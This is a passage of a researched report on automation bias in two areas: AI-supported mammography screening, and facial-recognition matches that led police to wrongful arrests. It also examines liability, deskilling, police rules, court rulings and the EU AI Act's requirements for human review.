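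This evidence is weak because the numbers are small and radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the AI, sometimes after seeing the tag in their worklist. They also recalled about the same share of tagged women in both groups, but recalls should have fallen if radiologists had become more willing to accept "normal". After adjusting for how radiologists chose the mammograms, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that AI raised cancer detection from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 women without increasing recalls.

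The Swedish MASAI trial gives stronger evidence because it randomly assigned 105,934 women. The AI marked suspicious spots and sorted mammograms so that about 90% needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If radiologists had relied too much on its low-risk ratings, more cancers should have appeared between screenings.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make an increase of more than about 18% with AI unlikely. AI raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% without lowering specificity.

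Recall rates have varied more from programme to programme. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that recalls fell by about 20% in a Danish programme after it adopted AI and rose by about 13% in a Spanish one. It attributes such differences to where a programme sets the threshold and how it settles disagreements, not to the algorithm. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) combined 13 studies covering about a million screens and found no significant average change in recalls.

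### Blame for overruling an AI that was right

Radiologists may become less willing to reject an AI's warnings if they expect courts to blame them when the AI turns out to be right. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient came to harm. Participants judged, as jurors would, whether the doctor was liable.

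*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) notes that lawyers had expected fear of lawsuits to discourage doctors from following AI. The American experiments suggest the opposite, since lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's advice. Tacconelli and colleagues extended this research to legal systems in which court-appointed experts decide who is liable.

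These experiments concerned treatment advice. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's mark on an image could be in a worse position. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the scan. A lawyer could then show a jury that the AI had drawn a box around the tumour and the radiologist had dismissed it. The jury would probably not see the many similar boxes that the radiologist had rightly dismissed.

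If radiologists accepted every AI warning to avoid blame, they would harm many healthy women. In the Scottish study, they would have recalled another 1,290 women, or 12% of everyone screened, on top of the 4.5% or so recalled by routine reading. Radiologists there and in Sweden rejected more than 95% of such warnings, so fear of blame did not make them accept everything. That fear could have more influence in the United States, where one radiologist usually decides alone.

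*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The review also notes that nobody has directly tested whether AI leads doctors to order more tests to protect themselves legally.

### Losing skill after routine use

Regular use of AI could also make people worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using it routinely. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4%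 of 648 after.

Chance does not easily explain a drop this large, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that AI may not have caused it. Patients in the second period may have differed from those in the first, and other things may have changed over the six months. The study also did not test whether the loss lasted. A better design would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres and then compare how doctors at all the centres perform without it.

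Even if AI did cause the whole drop, it could still improve detection overall. In two randomised trials described in the same review, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If a hospital gained that much when using AI and lost 6 points when not using it, detection would improve overall if it used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of procedures.

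If doctors lost skill, patients examined without AI would still be worse off. Mammography has such patients too, because the systems in the British studies could not read roughly one in ten mammograms, for example when the woman had breast implants. Less skilled radiologists would also be less likely to notice an AI's errors, which would make those errors more dangerous. No study has yet shown such a loss of skill among radiologists who read mammograms.

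### Good results despite over-reliance

Programmes count all the cancers found, whereas many experiments count what happens when the AI is wrong. Both kinds of result can be true of the same radiologists. With an AI that had missed every cancer in one set of mammograms, Taib and colleagues' readers lost about 45% of the cancers they would otherwise have found. Suppose radiologists in a screening programme behaved just as badly:

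| Out of 1,000 cancers | AI flags the cancer | AI misses the cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cancers | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Found without AI | 678 | 60 | 738 |
| Found with AI | 764 | 33 | 797 |

The 738 matches the sensitivity without AI in the MASAI trial. Apart from that and the 45% loss, the figures are hypothetical. They assume that radiologists accept half of the correct flags on cancers they would have missed. Sensitivity rises from 73.8% to 79.7%, close to the trial's 80.5% with AI, even though radiologists miss 27 cancers they would otherwise have found because the AI did not flag them.

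The same table shows that radiologists could find up to 86 more cancers by accepting the remaining correct flags, and 27 more by searching as carefully as they would without AI.

The way radiologists use the AI can also limit the harm from its errors. In the German study, radiologists formed an opinion before any warning appeared, and in the Swedish and Scottish studies of warnings, two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output. In many laboratory experiments, by contrast, one person sees a wrong answer from the start and has to reject it alone. However, radiologists in real programmes can be tired or short-staffed, which Brady and colleagues warn may strengthen automation bias.

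The published MASAI results can't show how many cancers radiologists missed because of the AI, but a further analysis might. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Kristina Lång, one of the trial's researchers, said the team is studying how AI affects radiologists by running the same system on the control group's mammograms. If radiologists using AI missed more cancers than those working without it, among mammograms the system rated low-risk, that would be evidence of over-reliance in a real screening programme.

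## From a face match to an arrest

When an AI's mistake leads radiologists to recall a healthy woman, further tests usually clear her. A biopsy, for example, examines tissue, so it can contradict the mammogram. But after a false face match, police can make an arrest without anyone considering evidence other than faces.

In a database search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, and the software returns a candidate list. Several people then have a chance to stop a false match:

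| Step | Who decides | How they could stop a false match |
|---|---|---|
| Probe image | Officer running the search | Decide that the picture is too poor to use |
| Candidate list | Reviewer | Decide that none of the faces is the right one |
| Investigation | Detective | Find evidence that the candidate was somewhere else |
| Photo line-up | Witness | Choose nobody, or choose someone else |
| Warrant | Prosecutor and judge | Ask what connects the person to the crime apart from their face |

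The process is less safe than its five checks suggest, because each person mostly sees what the previous one passed on. A judge who reads that a witness identified the suspect may never learn how the suspect's photograph got into the line-up.

### Choosing a face from the list

Australian passport officers review candidate lists to catch people applying under a false name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well they do this, using an earlier version of the Cognitec software that British police use. Participants saw an applicant's photograph with eight similar faces that the software had found among more than a million passport photographs. They had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there. Half the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant.

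| Group | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Passport officers check an average of 60 lists a day, but the review staff did no better than untrained people, and staff with more years of service were no more accurate than newer staff. The review staff would have scored 50% by answering "not there" every time, but would have caught no fraud.

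The examiners chose a wrong face less often than the others, but they missed the applicant just as often. In a police search, choosing a wrong face puts an innocent person under suspicion, so police could avoid some false leads by having examiners review the lists. White and colleagues could not tell whether training or natural ability made the examiners better. Scores among passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, and the researchers recommend using tests to choose reviewers.

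Police reviewers may do better than this, because they can take longer than 18 seconds and because two-thirds of the lists in the test were for children, teenagers and young adults, whose faces had proved harder to match in an earlier experiment. But they may also do worse, because the test used passport photographs, which are clear and taken from the front, unlike most pictures from a shop's camera.

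Larger databases also make the reviewer's task harder because they contain more lookalikes. Florida's shared police database holds about 40 million mugshots and driving licence photographs, according to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. At a threshold that allows one false match per million comparisons, a search of that database would return about 40 wrong faces. If the list were shorter than that, the reviewer would see only the most similar ones.

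### Why a line-up can repeat the mistake

In a photo line-up, a witness sees the suspect's photograph among photographs of fillers, people the police know to be innocent. Police usually choose fillers who resemble the suspect, but face search software selects a suspect who resembles the culprit. An innocent suspect found this way is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than the fillers do.

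The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) makes this argument in a lawsuit on behalf of Robert Dillon, whom Florida police arrested after a false match. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the witness's choice as the same algorithmic error surfacing twice. Bayes' rule shows how much the choice is worth as evidence:

odds of guilt after the choice = odds before × P(witness chooses suspect | guilty) / P(witness chooses suspect | innocent)

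Suppose a witness would choose a guilty suspect half the time. An innocent person who became a suspect because of an anonymous tip probably looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so the witness might choose them 10% of the time. Being chosen would then multiply the odds of guilt by 5. If the suspect came from a face search instead, the witness might choose an innocent one 40% of the time, and being chosen would multiply the odds by only 1.25. If the chance of guilt was 50% beforehand, the witness's choice would raise it to 83% in the first case and 56% in the second.

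Police could make the line-up more informative by choosing fillers who look as much like the probe image as the suspect does. Even then, the line-up would test only whether the suspect looks like the culprit.

### Arrests in and around Jacksonville

In Dillon's case, a false match passed every step. This account comes from the ACLU's allegations, which no court has yet tested. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer photographed a screen showing the surveillance video, in which the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office apparently searched with these photographs and reported a "93% match on facial features" with Dillon, but didn't mention how many other candidates the software had returned. The figure was a similarity score, not the probability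 that Dillon was the man.

The detective had several reasons to doubt the match. The restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer, which is hard to reconcile with Dillon living more than 300 miles away. Dillon told the detective by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Licence plate readers in the county had not recorded either of his vehicles around the time of the incident, though this is weak evidence because he could have travelled some other way.

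Two months after the incident, the manager chose Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had seen the culprit several times, which would normally make her identification more convincing, but she was wrong. The detective's warrant application included the face match and her identification but none of the contrary evidence. A judge signed the warrant, and police arrested Dillon in August 2024. He spent a night in jail and was prosecuted for months before the case ended.

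The same sheriff's office arrested Jalil Richardson over the sale of a stolen car in April 2025. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that the software had rated him an 85% match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he had been at work during the sale. It is unclear whether police knew about the time cards before the arrest. The only other investigative step Reason could identify was a line-up, which officers showed to the witness and the witness's brother. Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges.

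The sheriff's office replied that facial recognition is one tool among many, and that it would be wrong to assume the match was the deciding factor. Sheriff T.K. Waters had earlier said of Dillon's case that if anyone offered a match as grounds for arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. If officers counted the line-ups as further evidence, they could have believed they were meeting his standard.

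A face match can show who is in a picture, but detectives still have to establish how that person is connected to the crime. In a third Jacksonville case, police arrested the wrong man even though the software had matched the face correctly. The Florida Trib reports that a man sent sexual messages to an undercover officer posing as a child, along with photographs of a stranger he had found online. Officers used facial recognition to identify the stranger, a supermarket assistant manager, and arrested him. The sender had a previous conviction for the same offence, and his own profile picture did not match the photographs he sent.

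### How Fargo police got the wrong woman

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, made a similar mistake about what a match meant. In the spring of 2025, a woman used false identity documents to withdraw money from banks in the area. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake ID through their software, which returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo police then gave her name to the Fargo police.

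Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, later said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance photographs of the woman in the bank. "It's not an identification, it's a potential suspect," he said of the result, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. The photo on a fake ID may not show the person using it, so even a correct match to the ID photo would not have shown that Lipps was in a North Dakota bank.

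Bank records showed Lipps buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Her lawsuit alleges that her face, build and tattoos differed from those of the woman on camera. It also alleges that an investigator in West Fargo had reviewed the same lead and declined to seek a warrant, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. An ACLU lawyer told A&E that police had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA.

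News reports variously give Lipps's time in custody as four, five or six months. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* gives exact dates, which police provided to the broadcaster's network. Officers arrested her on 14 July 2025, and she left jail on 24 December, after 163 days, or a little over five months.

The false match may not account for all of that time. Police say the July arrest was for a probation violation, and Gulf News reports that part of her detention in Tennessee involved earlier, unrelated violations. The last 54 days are easier to attribute to the match because they followed her first court appearance in North Dakota on the fraud charges. For the first 35 of those days, the detective did not know she was in the state.

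The police's account has changed. The department first defended its safeguards, and Zibolski apologised the following week (Ratanpal, 2026). In its formal answer to the lawsuit, the city denied that detectives had relied on the match alone but acknowledged having had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. By 2 December 2026, the city had asked the court to dismiss the case (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

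### Alerts about someone who is still there

Live facial recognition checks the faces of people passing a camera against a watchlist and alerts staff to possible matches. Unlike Fargo's detectives, an officer who receives an alert is usually close enough to the person to question them.

Security guards stopped Jason Killinger at a casino in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023. The casino's system had reportedly matched him with "100 percent certainty" to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, officer Richard Jager phoned a supervisor about the conflict between the match and the licence. The supervisor told him to arrest Killinger and use fingerprints to establish who he was.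 Jager suggested that Killinger might have conspired with staff at the state's licensing office.

Jager noticed the contrary evidence and sought advice, but he explained the evidence away instead of questioning the match. A false alert was much more likely than a conspiracy to give a false licence to a man banned for sleeping in a casino. In a deposition in January 2026, Jager accepted full responsibility and testified that the match had needed corroboration and had none. He also said that Reno police customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses. The department had no policy on facial recognition.

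Police use live recognition in public places too. In a 2026 trial described in Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of which were wrong. The police published an error rate of 0.0009%, which is the share of all scans that led to a wrong alert:

wrong alerts per scan = 8 / 905,000 ≈ 0.0009%

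wrong alerts per alert = 8 / 209 ≈ 3.8%

An officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs the second figure, the share of alerts that are wrong. That share depends heavily on how many wanted people pass the camera. If only a tenth as many wanted people had passed, and the system had flagged innocent people at the same rate, there would have been about 20 correct alerts and still eight wrong ones. About 28% of alerts would then have been wrong, but the published rate would barely have changed.

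At 3.8%, an officer has good reason to approach the person and check their identity. Under the force's policy, a live alert alone is not grounds for arrest, and officers are supposed to confirm a match before they intervene. The figures do not show how often officers rejected an alert.

For the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six deployments that produced 42 usable alerts. Officers judged 16 of them not credible and tried to stop someone after the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and checked the identities of the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person.

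The London officers did not accept every alert, but most of the people they checked were not the ones they wanted. A stop is a way of testing an alert, so these mistakes do not necessarily show poor judgement. Officers who wait until they are sure will miss wanted people, but each mistaken stop burdens somebody who has done nothing wrong. The study cannot show whether officers were right to dismiss the other 16 alerts, since nobody checked those people's identities.

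### What the known cases can and cannot show

The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on false matches. Reason dates the earliest to 2019. In more than half of the cases, a witness had picked the innocent person from a photo line-up. This is good evidence that line-ups often fail to catch false matches, but it does not show how often they succeed, because when a witness rejects a lookalike and the police drop the lead, no wrongful arrest takes place.

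The count also can't be used to calculate the rate of wrongful arrests, because nobody has a matching total of American searches. Police in Britain alone run more than 25,000 searches a month on their national database, according to Eurasia Review. The fifteen known cases could be a tiny share of searches, a small fraction of all wrongful arrests, or both.

Some cases probably never become public because the accused never learn about the search. In Kentucky, a detective told a court that he had used "investigative tools" to find a photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, but did not mention facial recognition, according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. Neither Osorio nor Killinger is on the ACLU's list of examples.

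Other cases are hard to classify. Police in Minnesota jailed Kylese Perryman for five days over a carjacking and robbery. Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) reports conflicting accounts of whether analysts using facial recognition software or a detective comparing photographs misidentified him. Biometric Update reports that most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black. This is consistent with the higher false match rates some algorithms have for Black faces, but differences in whom police search for could also contribute.

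Police chiefs often blame the investigation instead of the software. Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023) reports that Detroit's chief did so after his officers wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was pregnant. Both can be at fault. Without the false match, the police would probably have had no reason to investigate Woodruff, and a better investigation might have revealed the mistake.

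### What the rules require besides a match

Many police forces have a rule that a match is only a lead. Jacksonville Beach's written order calls results "strictly investigative leads", and the terms of Florida's shared database are similar. Florence, Kentucky, where the detective in Osorio's case worked, also has this rule. Fargo and Reno had no such rule, so wrongful arrests have happened in places with and without one.

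A lead-only rule is weak because it does not specify what else an officer needs. The ACLU notes that Jacksonville Beach's order gives no guidance on what corroboration to obtain, how to build a line-up, or what to tell a judge about the search. A detective could compare the photographs personally or arrange a line-up and believe they had complied, although both steps mostly test the same resemblance that produced the match.

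Detroit accepted a stricter rule in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020. Its officers may no longer hold a line-up based on a match alone, or seek a warrant based only on a match and the resulting line-up. They must document independent, reliable evidence and have a supervisor review it. Indiana also bars arrests based only on a match followed by a line-up, according to the ACLU.

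Eurasia Review proposes testing such cases by asking what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects the person to the crime without the algorithm's suggestion. By the ACLU's account, there would have been none against Dillon, and none appears in the public reports on Richardson. The answer is disputed in Lipps's case, because Fargo maintains that its detectives also used other methods.

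Fargo's new rules may not prevent a similar arrest. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that unit commanders must be involved before detectives use facial recognition and must track every submission, and that only state or federal bodies may run the searches. These rules would have ruled out West Fargo's search, but a false match from an approved system could still lead to a wrongful arrest if nobody looked for other evidence.

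American courts are also beginning to set limits. In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). A man had tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque in Florence. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a face recognition search on a clear picture from the bank's cameras and concluded that the man was Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had been at work there.

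The ruling lets Osorio's lawsuit continue and, for now, denies Kilmer the immunity that often protects officials from paying damages. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and at this stage the judge had to assume that Osorio's version of the facts was true. The principle also covers a match with no corroboration. Unlike Detroit's rule, it does not clearly settle what happens when the only corroboration is a line-up built around the match.

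Some courts have been less strict about what police must disclose. In Ohio, a trial judge excluded evidence after a detective obtained a search warrant without revealing the use of facial recognition. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. If detectives can leave a facial recognition search out of a warrant application, the judge may not know there is a match to question.

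The European Union's 2024 AI Act deals more directly with the people who review matches. Article 5 restricts live facial recognition by police in public places and bars any decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone if it is based only on the system's output. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces, it also forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check for police and border agencies where it would be disproportionate.

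The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for these oversight duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

### Whether a second reviewer is independent

Suppose each reviewer in a two-person check wrongly accepts 20% of false candidates. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 4%.

But they are looking at the same photographs, and some false candidates resemble the suspect much more than others. Suppose that half are obvious mismatches, which neither reviewer ever accepts, and the other half are close lookalikes, which each accepts 40% of the time. Each reviewer still accepts 20% overall, but both now accept 8%:

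0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8%

If the second reviewer also knows that the first one accepted the match, they may require less evidence to agree, as people did in experiments that put a "same person" label on pairs of faces. If that knowledge raised their acceptance of lookalikes from 40% to 60%, both would accept 12% of false candidates:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12%

These figures are illustrative, but even in the worst case the second reviewer catches 40% of the first reviewer's mistakes. So a two-person check is worthwhile, though the chance that it lets a false match through could be three times the figure from the simple calculation.

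Police could reduce the problem by hiding the first reviewer's decision until the second has recorded an answer. They could also give the second reviewer the probe image with several candidates, without revealing the first reviewer's choice. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to real candidate lists to measure how often reviewers miss a match. Adding known mismatches would show how often reviewers accept a lookalike.

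However, even a reviewer who never makes a mistake about faces can only tell whether two pictures show the same person. Such a reviewer would have confirmed the match to the assistant manager in Jacksonville, because the photographs were of him. To clear him, someone had to find out who had sent the photographs.
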